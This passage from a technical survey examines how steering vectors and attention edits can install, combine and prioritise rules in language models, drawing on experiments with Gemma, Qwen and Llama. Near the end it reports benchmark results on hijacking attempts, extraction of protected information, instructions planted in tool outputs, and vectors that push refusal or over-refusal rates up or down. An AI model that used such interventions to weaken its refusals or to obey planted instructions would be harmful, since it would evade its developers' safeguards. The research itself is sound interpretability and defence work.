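Some of the gain remains even when the scaling doesn't target the instruction. In an ablation that averaged two measures of accuracy, scaling the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens raised the score from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the instruction's tokens. Some of the random tokens may have belonged to the instruction, but the scaling and checking could also help regardless of which tokens are scaled. IFEval mixes rules with and without arguments, so the overall gain doesn't measure how much attention scaling helps with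 arguments.

The check also prevents DIRECTER from correcting the model when the model is confident. In the hardest failures Rana studied, the banned word still had an average probability of 0.86 after the ban. At that probability, no other token could exceed 0.14, but DIRECTER would require 0.43, so it would let the banned word through.

Kang and Kim used a version of IFEval in which GPT-4o mini had rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, so that DIRECTER could identify which keys to scale. Real prompts often mix the two, so the method needs another way to find the instructions. DIRECTER also can't install a rule that isn't in the prompt, which a developer would want a safety vector to do.

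## Conditions and exceptions: what one direction can and cannot compute

A steering vector is the same on every input, but a rule with a condition requires different behavior on different inputs. Simple algebra shows which of these rules a single direction can represent. It also shows that reading a rule's output from an activation is a different task from making the model follow the rule by adding a vector, though the two are easy to confuse.

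### A fixed vector only moves the threshold

Take the rule "refuse medical questions unless the user is a clinician". Let p be 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other, and let e be 1 if the user is a clinician and 0 if not. Suppose the model refuses when the dot product of its activation h with a readout vector w is above a threshold. If we add a steering vector v, the score becomes

w·(h + v) = w·h + w·v

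The last term doesn't contain h, so it changes every input's score by the same amount. We could get the same result by moving the threshold.

If the readout measures only p, every medical question scores 1 and every other question scores 0. Depending on v, the model will refuse everything, only medical questions, or nothing. No choice of v exempts clinicians, because their medical questions have the same score as everyone else's.

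A fixed vector can still switch on a condition that the readout already computes. Suppose the model refuses when the score p − e exceeds 1.5, where p is 1 for a medical question, e is 1 for a clinician, and both are otherwise 0. The score is never above 1, so the model never refuses. Adding a vector that raises every score by 1 makes the model refuse exactly when a non-clinician asks a medical question. The vector contains no information about clinicians, though a researcher who saw only the behavior might conclude that it contains the exception. This is a very simple case of the circuit view, in which a vector starts a procedure that the model already has.

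### Reading a rule with exceptions

Reading the verdict is easier, provided that each condition has its own feature in the activation. "P unless E" is then

p − e > 0.5

A medical question from a non-clinician scores 1. The other three cases score 0 or −1, so a single direction is enough to classify all four cases correctly.

An exception can have its own exception. Suppose the model should answer clinicians' medical questions except when they ask about their own treatment, and let f be 1 when a question is about the user's own treatment. "P unless E, except when F" is

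3p − 2e + f > 1.5

| Case | Score | Refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, not a clinician | 3 | Yes |
| Medical, not a clinician, own treatment | 4 | Yes |
| Medical, clinician | 1 | No |
| Medical, clinician, own treatment | 2 | Yes |
| Not medical (four cases) | −2 to 1 | No |

The smaller weights in 2p − e + f would also work here, but the larger ones let us add another exception. If the model should answer a clinician's question about their own treatment in an emergency, we can subtract g, which is 1 in an emergency. The score 3p − 2e + f − g, with the same threshold, gives the right verdict in all 16 cases.

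Computer scientists call an ordered list of exceptions a decision list. In *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, Klivans and Servedio describe it as essentially a nested "if-then-else" statement, in which the first condition that holds determines the outcome. A single linear readout can compute a decision list of any length, but the readout's weights may have to grow exponentially with that length.

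The weights grow because each condition must outweigh every combination of deeper conditions that points the other way. When the exceptions alternate between refusing and answering, as in the rule above, the smallest whole-number weights are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two. The largest weight is 55 with ten levels and 6,765 with twenty. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Proskurin, 2022) cites a 1994 proof by Beigel that implies exponential growth for any linear readout of an alternating list. It also shows that much smaller weights are enough if the readout can use products of conditions, such as a feature for "medical and clinician".

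Large weights make a readout sensitive to small errors. With ten levels, the lowest score that should produce a refusal is only 1 above the highest score that shouldn't, so the threshold has a margin of 0.5 on each side. An error of 1% in p shifts the score by 0.55, which is enough to reverse some verdicts.

Most written safety rules have two or three levels, so this growth rarely matters. The assumption that each condition has a clean feature is harder to satisfy. If a user mentions working at a hospital without giving a job title, e might be 0.5. A medical question would then score 0.5 on p − e, which is the threshold. A readout with the correct logical form can still fail because the model doesn't represent one of the conditions clearly.

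### Why swapping the outcomes defeats a linear readout

Some rules can't be computed with any choice of weights. Suppose one developer tells a model to refuse topics on a list, and another tells it to refuse topics that aren't on the list. Let p be 1 if the topic is on the list, and let m be 1 if the list contains the allowed topics. The model should refuse when exactly one of p and m is 1, which is an exclusive-or.

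Assume that some weights a and b and some threshold t give the right verdict, with refusals above t:

| p | m | Correct verdict | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Answer | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Refuse | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | Refuse | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | Answer | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last requirement, so no linear readout of p and m can compute the rule.

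The model can get around this by computing a third feature. A single neuron with output q = max(0, p + m − 1) is active only when p and m are both 1, and the test p + m − 2q > 0.5 then gives the right answer in all four cases. So we may find a direction for an exclusive-or after a nonlinear layer has combined the conditions, even though none existed before.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) found such directions in a small artificial network, where a linear readout could recover the exclusive-or of two inputs from four groups of neurons. The sum of its squared weights was almost six times that of a readout for either input alone, so a probe with a ridge penalty would favor the single-input feature.

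This matters when a researcher has tested only one version of a rule. If m is always 0, the exclusive-or equals p, so a probe that seems to detect "the topic is on the list" may instead detect "the model should refuse". The researcher can distinguish the two only by swapping the rule's outcomes.

### Separating the condition from the answer

Activation patching has the same problem. Under the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", 7 and 2 differ both in whether the condition holds and in which word the model should output. If copying an activation from the run on 7 to the run on 2 changes the answer, either difference could be responsible.

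Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, solved this by also using prompts with the outcomes swapped. Each prompt contained a rule, eight worked examples and a new number. In the base prompt, the rule was the original one and the number was greater than 5, so the right answer was "dog". They took the activation at the last token of each of three other prompts and copied it into the base run, one layer at a time. The expected result depends on what the activation carries:

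| Source of the activation | Its own answer | Result if it carries the truth of the condition | Result if it carries the answer word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule, smaller number | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, larger number | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, smaller number | Dog | Cat | Dog |

They also ran each test in the other direction, starting from a number that wasn't greater than 5. They counted a change of answer only if the two possible answers had a combined probability of at least 0.30, so that a patch couldn't succeed merely by damaging the model's output.

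For English prompts in Gemma-3-4B, activations from layers 20 to 22 carried whether the condition was true. Copying them from the swapped rule with a larger number never changed the answer, while copying them from the swapped rule with a smaller number changed it in 97% to 100% of cases. At layer 23, copying with the larger number changed the answer in 99% of cases and copying with the smaller number never did, so the activation there carried the answer word.

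The model seems to evaluate the condition at the number's token and then move the result to the end of the prompt. Patching the number's token had the strongest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. At the last token, patching along a single learned direction for the truth value produced 67% of the full shift between the two answers' scores, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same length. The linear view therefore works fairly well for the condition's truth value.

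### Three models and six languages

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rules but kept the answer words in English. The models answered at least 92.6% of the base prompts correctly in every combination of model and language.

The truth value counted as a separable signal only if it met a strict criterion set before the tests. At the layer where changing only the number had the largest effect, copying from the swapped rule had to change the answer at least 60% of the time when that rule had a smaller number, and at most 20% of the time when it had a larger one. The truth value met this criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language.

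The exception was Tamil in Qwen3-8B, which reached 57%, short of the 60% criterion. The choice of layer probably explains this better than anything about Tamil. In Qwen, changing the number worked almost equally well over a range of layers, so tiny differences determined which layer the procedure picked. At layer 23, where the truth value was clearest, all six languages met the criterion.

The changeover was also less abrupt outside Gemma-3-4B. In Qwen, the truth value was clearest at layer 23, but the answer word replaced it only at layer 30. Between those layers, activations from the swapped rule with a smaller number had a weaker effect, though changing the number under the original rule still reliably changed the answer.

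Patching at the earlier layers replaces the whole activation at the last token, but the answer still follows the base prompt's rule. Later layers must therefore get the rule's outcomes from earlier tokens through attention. This is good evidence for the circuit view of conditional rules, in which the activation encodes whether the condition holds and the model gets the matching outcome from the prompt.

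### Conditions with different thresholds

The 5 in "greater than 5" is an argument, so we would also like to know whether the model handles other values in the same way. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested several conditions in Gemma-3-4B:

| Condition | Accuracy without patching | Best layer for changing the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater than 3 | 87.5% | 27 |
| Greater than 5 | 100% | 20 |
| Greater than 7 | 97.9% | 29 |
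| One of 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 97.9% | 20 |
| The letter is a vowel | 85.4% | 22 |

For every condition, copying from a prompt with the opposite verdict changed the answer in 100% of cases at the best layer, and in at least 97% from layer 21 onward.

This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because the rule's outcomes were never swapped, so the patch changed the truth value and the answer together. In the main experiment, this model's activations carried the answer word from layer 23 onward, and the best layers for "greater than 3" and "greater than 7" come well after that. The high success rate from layer 21 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the truth value is available before the answer word.

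A patch between prompts with different thresholds would be more informative. Suppose the base prompt has the threshold 7 and the number 2, so the answer is "cat". We copy in the activation from a prompt with the threshold 3 and the number 5, where the answer is "dog". If the activation carries the verdict "true", the model should now answer "dog". If it carries the number 5, later layers will compare 5 with 7 and the answer will still be "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar say that this patch would settle which one the activation carries, but they didn't run it. Their existing evidence favors the verdict, since the number's own token no longer matters by layer 20.

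One of the tested rules had more than two outcomes. It required Gemma-3-4B to sort numbers into three ranges and answer "dog", "cat" or "cow". Copying at layers 18 to 22 again transferred the condition but not the answer word. This signal can therefore distinguish at least three cases, which makes it more like a choice of branch than a yes or no.

### No reusable direction for choosing the answer

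Thavarasa and Sukumar next looked for a part of the activation that selects the answer word, at the first layer where the answer word was clearly dominant. They trained a subspace of one to eight dimensions so that replacing the activation's component in that subspace with the component from a prompt with the rule swapped would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat".

This worked on every held-out example in all three models, even with one dimension. But applying the same subspace to rules with the answers "fox" and "owl" changed the answer in at most 1.3% of cases in Gemma-3-4B and in none in the other two models. In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace trained on English prompts still exchanged "dog" and "cat" in 97% to 100% of Tamil and Chinese prompts. The subspace was therefore specific to the two answer words, not to the language of the rule.

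Training on more words didn't help much. A subspace trained on both "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" worked perfectly on those pairs but less than 1% of the time on "fox"/"owl". On "flag"/"approve", whose meanings resemble "block" and "allow", its success rate reached 46% but varied erratically with the number of dimensions.

These results count against a general "swap the outcomes" direction, but only at the place where Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for it. By that layer the activation already contains the answer word, so the training could succeed by finding the difference between "dog" and "cat", and there is no reason to expect that difference to affect "fox". This explains the Gemma results better than the Qwen results, because in Qwen the trained direction was almost perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes the two answers. A reusable switch could still exist at earlier tokens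 or in a nonlinear form, and Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they tested neither possibility.

They warn that an intervention on the action in a rule such as "if the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer" may stop working if somebody changes "refuse" to "decline", while an intervention on the condition should carry over to new wordings. In Gemma-3-4B, they confirmed that the condition is still separable when the answers are "block"/"allow" and "flag"/"approve". Copying from the same rule with a smaller number changed the answer in 99% of cases, while copying from the swapped rule with a larger number changed it in none.

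The part of the warning about "refuse" and "decline" is less certain. In the experiment, the model only had to print one of two words, but a model refusing a request can phrase the refusal in many ways. A direction that makes a model refuse might therefore depend less on particular words than one that makes it print "refuse". The tests used only one condition at a time, so they don't cover rules with an exception.

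### How a constant vector can have conditional effects

The algebra at the start of this section assumed a linear readout, but a model has many nonlinear layers after the point where a researcher adds a vector. Suppose a later neuron is active only when two signals are both on, like the one in the exclusive-or example. A steering vector can then turn on one signal for every input and still have an effect only when the input meets the condition that turns on the other.

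Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function by training only the constant added to each neuron's input. In one experiment, they trained a separate set of constants for each of seven image-classification tasks, keeping the weights of the 32,000-neuron network the same. On most of the tasks, the network performed nearly as well as a fully trained one.

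A steering vector has much less freedom than this. Williams and colleagues could set the constant for each neuron independently, whereas adding one vector to the residual stream shifts all the neurons in the next layer together, in proportions fixed by the model's weights. The theorem shows that constant inputs can produce conditions, but not that a steering vector can produce any particular safety rule.

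Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adding a trained steering vector can make a language model follow a conditional rule. They trained a vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options if the prompt contained a certain cue and safe options otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the cue. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost 100% of the time.

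Wang and colleagues suggest that the model does this through attention. Adding the vector changes the last token's queries, which determine how strongly its attention heads attend to earlier tokens. If the new queries match the key of the cue, the heads copy information from the cue that favors risky options. Without the cue, that information isn't there to copy. As support, they report that the cue stopped working when they replaced the steered queries at the last token with the original ones in all the later layers, but they call this evidence preliminary.

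A formula from Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, makes the mechanism precise. Let Aᵢ and Aⱼ be a head's attention to tokens i and j, with keys kᵢ and kⱼ. If we add a constant vector u to the query, the ratio between them becomes

(Aᵢ / Aⱼ) · exp(u·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. The change depends on which keys are in the prompt, even though u is always the same.

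For example, suppose a head attends equally to ten tokens, one of which is the cue, and u raises the cue's score by 4 without affecting the others. The cue's share of attention rises from 10% to 86%. If none of the ten tokens is the cue, each token's share stays at 10%.

Attention seems much less important for ordinary refusal steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that holding all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced steering's effect by only 8.83%.

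### Where the conditional vector failed to generalize

Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. For the conditional task, they tested whether the steered model could report that its behavior depended on a cue, and it did worse than the original model.

The vector may not have caused the failure, because fine-tuning the model's weights also gave near-perfect results on new examples and poor results on the test. Earlier researchers reported better results from fine-tuning, so the task isn't impossible. The test also measures only whether the model can describe its behavior. A developer who wanted to install a safety rule this way would need evidence that the condition still works when the cue or the surrounding text changes, which the test doesn't measure.

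### When fine-tuning acts like a constant vector

On tasks without a condition, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often comes close to adding a constant vector. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In one task, they trained the model on distances between real cities and an anonymous "City 12345", then tested whether it could name the city.

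In one experiment, LoRA applied at a single layer added vectors to the activation that could have varied over 64 dimensions, but almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The vectors came from 20 tokens in the training data and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to prefer safe options, the average vector promoted words including "cautious" and "lowering".

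This result does not show that the vector is constant, because its length and sign could still depend on the input. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a similarity of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions. The comparison also left out the conditional task, where we would most expect such variation. Wang and colleagues extracted a constant vector from LoRA for a task in which the model had to infer a mathematical function from examples, and used the vector alone. It matched LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalized less well.

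*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar constant shift in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to a fine-tuned model's activations made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gave a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

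The researchers suspect this is a form of overfitting, and they found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push toward cakes reduces the model's errors. Training data for a refusal rule with exceptions would include both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, so a constant push toward refusal would cause errors on the requests it should answer. These results may therefore not extend to conditional rules.

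*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes when a shift in activations can reproduce a small change in a model's weights. The required shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on the same input, so it doesn't have to be the same for every input. The paper's steering method computes the shift from the current activation. It came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

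The simplest case shows how much this adds. Suppose the strength of the push depends on the activation, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's method, so that we add a vector u multiplied by a·h, where a is another vector that measures some feature. The refusal score becomes

w·h + (w·u)(a·h)

If w·h = p, a·h = e and w·u = −1, the new score is p − e, so the model now exempts clinicians. Conditional activation steering similarly adds a refusal vector only if a separate check detects a chosen condition.

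A linear strength like this still can't install a swappable rule. The new score is a weighted sum of the features already in h, so if those are only p and m, it can't compute their exclusive-or. We would need a strength that depends nonlinearly on p and m, or a feature elsewhere in the model that already combines them.

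## Several rules at once: whether their vectors add

Real policies are lists of rules. A company might tell its chatbot to answer in the customer's language, keep a formal tone, stay under 100 words and never name a competitor. On the linear view, a developer could get the chatbot to follow all four rules by steering it with the sum of their vectors.

### When two vectors can be added

Let u₁ be the unit vector for a formal tone and u₂ the one for brevity, and let ρ be their dot product, which is also their cosine similarity. Adding αu₁ + βu₂ to an activation changes its position by

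along u₁: α + ρβ

along u₂: β + ρα

If the vectors are perpendicular, ρ is 0 and each rule gets the strength the developer chose. If ρ = 0.4 and the developer wants a change of 5 along both vectors, setting α = β = 5 gives 7 along each, which is 40% too much. With ρ = −0.4, the same setting gives 3. Interference also occurs when the developer wants only the formal tone. With ρ = 0.4, adding 5u₁ raises the position along the brevity vector by 2.

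*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) extends this to any number of rules with a Gram matrix G, the table of dot products between every pair of vectors. If w is the list of chosen strengths, the actual changes are Gw. Small overlaps can add up when a policy has many rules. If ten rules each have a strength of 5 and every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.1, every position changes by 9.5 instead of 5.

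A developer who knows G can correct for this by solving for the right strengths. In the example with ρ = 0.4, strengths of about 3.6 give a change of 5 along each vector. To get 5 along u₁ and nothing along u₂, the developer needs to add 5.95u₁ − 2.38u₂.

But this corrects only the positions along the steering vectors. Park and colleagues showed that the vector that changes a concept can differ from the one that measures it, so two perpendicular steering vectors can still interfere. Later layers are also nonlinear, so the effect of two changes together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

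Adding separate vectors for numbers and nouns also loses which number goes with which noun. If a developer added vectors for "4", "bullet points", "2" and "headings" to represent "4 bullet points and 2 headings", the sum would be identical to the one for "2 bullet points and 4 headings". The developer has to bind each number to its noun before adding the rules, for example by computing a single vector for "4 bullet points".

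### One layer or several

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 to follow two instructions at once by adding each instruction's vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. They kept the vectors separate because van der Weij and colleagues had found that merging them mostly failed. Compliance with both instructions improved when they paired a format with a length limit, and lowercase text with a banned word. Stolfo and colleagues expected more trouble with conflicting instructions.

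Two vectors added at separate layers still overlap, because the residual stream carries the earlier vector forward and the activation contains both once the later one is added. Using separate layers more likely helps because each vector can be added at the layer where it works best.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined a vector for output language with one for conciseness in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The combination generally did worse than written instructions, and results varied widely between languages. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in most layers but overlapped slightly in late ones. Kang and colleagues suspect this overlap caused the problems, because a language vector combined more reliably with another vector that it overlapped less.

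This explanation is doubtful because they added both vectors in the first half of each model, and the overlap appeared later. Some of the variation may come from measuring length in tokens, since an equally brief answer probably scored worse in a language whose text splits into more tokens.

### What each extra trait costs

The most direct comparison of ways to combine vectors comes from Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They computed vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector they tuned the layer and the strength. Then they steered for two traits at once in four ways:

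- adding the vectors after removing from one its component along the other
- adding each vector at a different layer
- averaging the vectors at their tuned strengths
- scaling the vectors to length one, averaging them, and multiplying by one shared strength

A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for expressing the traits and for coherence:

| Method | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
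| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The same traits averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama on their own, so every method of combining them lost at least 15 points. Subbiah and colleagues treated a coherence score below 75 as poor. By that standard, averaging unit vectors at layer 20 was the best compromise, although one trait was usually stronger than the other.

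Removing the overlap didn't help much, but this was a weak test of whether overlap is the problem. The correction fully removes the extra change along only one of the two vectors. In the example with ρ = 0.4, replacing u₂ with u₂ − 0.4u₁ brings the change along u₁ back to 5, but the change along u₂ is still 6.2. When two traits had different best layers, this method was the same as adding each vector at its own layer.

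Part of the loss would occur even if the vectors were perpendicular. Averaging n perpendicular unit vectors and multiplying the result by 8 pushes the activation 8/n along each trait's vector and moves it a total distance of 8/√n. With four traits instead of one, each push falls from 8 to 2 and the total distance falls from 8 to 4. Keeping every push at 8 would instead raise the total distance from 8 to 16 and disturb the model more, as with longer lists of forbidden words in Taboo.

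Subbiah and colleagues' results for up to four traits fit this arithmetic. They tested combinations of traits on writing emails and summaries, and with every method the traits became weaker as more were added. With four, most methods produced text that showed the traits weakly or not at all. Answers steered with averaged unit vectors became more coherent as traits were added, while the other methods made the text incoherent. Retuning the strengths for each number of traits might have helped. The change of task also contributed to the weak results, since many of the vectors worked less well on emails and summaries even when used alone.

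### Rotating instead of adding

Overlaps as large as 0.4 do occur. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B and found that their cosines ranged from −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" to 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". Vectors for personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so the longest would dominate a plain sum.

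Their method, also called ORBIT, rotates the activation within the small subspace that contains all the trait vectors. It turns the part of the activation inside this subspace toward any traits it points away from, keeping its length the same, and leaves the part outside unchanged. For example, if there are two perpendicular trait vectors and the inside part has coordinates (−3, −4) along them, ORBIT weights the traits by 3 and 4 and turns this part to (3, 4). If both coordinates were already positive, ORBIT would not turn it. An optional step then adds a small extra push.

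Ghasemi and colleagues scored the combinations with a measure that is positive only if every trait improves. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sum of tone vectors scored 2.52 for one tone, 0.44 for two and −0.13 for three. ORBIT's rotation scored higher each time (2.76, 0.81 and 0.02), but its score was almost zero with three tones. It did better with three personality traits, scoring 0.99 while the sum scored 0.11.

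### Learning how the vectors interact

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the sum but trained its strengths. At every layer, their method changes the activation h by

h → h + Σ (wₐ·h + bₐ) dₐ

Here dₐ is a fixed difference-in-means direction for rule a, and the bracketed expression is a gate that sets the direction's strength, which can be negative, from the current activation. In the joint version, the gates for two rules were trained together, with both vectors active, on answers that followed both rules.

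They tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine output languages with a behavior such as formality, humor or refusal. The score, out of 100, is low if the answer fails on the language, the behavior or relevance:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
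| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

The directions were the same whether the gates were trained together or separately, so the gain of almost 18 points came entirely from the strengths. The directions also had low cosine similarity, so overlap can't explain most of the trouble with constant strengths. A test of general knowledge in two Llama models supports this. Accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two, but 63.9% with jointly trained gates.

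In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the gates for two rules more active at the same time, but they had the same sign only 39% of the time, down from 71%. The model therefore often needed a push along one rule's direction and against the other's at the same token, which no fixed pair of strengths can provide.

The method still adds the rules' vectors within each layer, without multiplying one rule's gate by another's. The rules interact because training adjusts each gate to the presence of the other rule, and because each gate's input is an activation that the other rule's vector has already changed in earlier layers. The method keeps the directions of the linear view but loses much of its convenience, because the right strengths for a rule now depend on which other rules apply. A developer with 100 rules would have 4,950 pairs to train, before considering combinations of three or more.

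In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum of vectors with a trained network that takes a single written description of all the constraints. The network moves an activation partway toward random noise, then back to an activation that fits the description. They tested it on prompts that already contained five or ten constraints, including required phrases and openings. Adding a direction for each type of constraint changed the success rate by less than one percentage point in all three models. UniSteer raised it by 0 to 2.6 points, and its best score with ten constraints was only 13%.

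Those summed directions may have failed for a reason unrelated to summing. The "end with" direction, for example, probably lost the specific ending, as the averaged vector for closing sentences did. UniSteer takes the description as input, so it has access to the specific ending. Its edits also varied by position. For a required opening, they aligned most closely with that constraint's direction at the start of the answer.

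### Why a sum cannot settle a conflict

So far, the model could in principle follow all the rules at once, but rules can also conflict. Suppose the system prompt, which the developer writes, sets a minimum of 10 words and the user sets a maximum of 3. The system prompt should normally take precedence, so the answer should be long. If the two limits are swapped, the answer should be short. But the sum of the two vectors is the same in both cases, even if they are perpendicular and add perfectly, so it doesn't indicate which rule takes precedence.

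If both rules instead push along a single direction for length, the sum is a compromise. An answer of six words breaks both rules.

The developer could give the system prompt's vector more weight, but that would be wrong whenever the rules are compatible. If the user had asked for at most 20 words, the model should follow both rules. Priority is therefore a conditional rule that the model follows the user unless that would break a system rule. To apply it, the model has to compare the system prompt's 10 with the user's 3 or 20 and keep track of who set each limit.

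### Strengthening the system prompt

Developers train models to follow such an order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy, but models often violate it. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026) tried to restore it with a method called V-Steer. Both instructions stay in the prompt, and V-Steer changes how much information attention heads copy from each.

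A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which hold the information it can copy from each earlier token. V-Steer calculates how much each head's copying from the two instructions contributes to the score of the first token the model is about to write. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the system's instruction and 60% to the user's, their effective weights become 0.70 and 0.15. V-Steer does this once, before the answer begins, and the model uses the changed values throughout the answer.

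On simple conflicts, such as English against French or uppercase against lowercase, three models followed the system prompt 4% to 18% of the time. V-Steer raised this to between 70% and 92%. When "You must always follow this constraint" was added to the system prompt, the rate never exceeded 32%. The choice of heads also mattered, since in Llama-3.1-8B, editing only the heads that V-Steer leaves alone gave a rate of 5% to 16%, close to the rate without steering.

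A broader benchmark, IHEval, shows where the method fails. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores in percent, with the last column adding a written reminder of the hierarchy:

| Type of conflict | Unsteered | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules about the output, single turn | 14.5 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Text generation tasks | 7.1 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Classification tasks | 0.1 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
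| Attempts to hijack the model | 19.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Attempts to extract protected information | 11.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Instructions planted in tool outputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that protecting information is harder because the model has to withhold something rather than carry out a specific instruction. They attribute the failure on tool outputs to the special formatting around the planted instructions. Conflicts over length could be difficult because V-Steer chooses heads by their effect on the first token, and "at least 10 words" and "at most 3" may both allow the same first word.

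The researcher also decides which instruction has priority, by marking the one for V-Steer to strengthen. In another experiment, a user message contained conflicting demands from a "CEO" and an "intern". Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO 42% of the time, and V-Steer reduced this to 15% when Zeng and colleagues marked the intern's demand. When they tried to find the conflicting passages automatically from attention patterns, compliance in the simplest test was 34%, compared with 83% when they marked the whole system and user messages.

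V-Steer also does not check whether the instructions conflict. On IHEval prompts where they agreed, it lowered the average score by 2 points, but the scores for resisting hijacking and protecting information fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. Because it marks whole messages, it also weakens the user's actual question. At the default strengths, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user's message by a quarter instead of three quarters kept accuracy at 64.2%, but compliance in the simplest test then reached only 61%.

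## Where safety rules sit: refusal directions and the categories they distinguish

When a model refuses to suggest a drug dose, its activations could represent the facts that the rule depends on (the question is medical and the user isn't a clinician), the decision to refuse, or the reason the model is about to give. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on answered requests from the mean on refused ones. The result could represent any combination of these, but an auditor who wants to know the rule needs the part that represents the facts.

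In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction. A position along one direction can represent whether to refuse, but not which of a policy's many categories applied, so any representation of the categories must lie outside that direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a difference-in-means vector for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Four involve requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The eleventh comes from a benchmark for over-refusal, or refusing requests that the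 rule allows.

In Gemma-2-9B, vectors for the same kind of refusal, computed from different prompts, had average cosine similarities above 0.95. Vectors for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though crime and hate speech reached 0.92. Unqualified advice, the kind most like the rule about medical questions, had a similarity of 0.80 with crime. The vectors for general safety and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.13.

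Joad and colleagues then added each vector while the models responded to 100 prompts they should refuse and 100 harmless ones. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. In Gemma, every vector raised refusals to at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Vectors with quite different directions therefore had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused.

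This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because vectors can't differ much in their effects when the model refuses almost everything. At moderate strengths, the safety vectors took effect sooner than the others and produced a larger gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. But every vector raised both rates together, as we would expect if a fixed vector mainly moves a refusal threshold.

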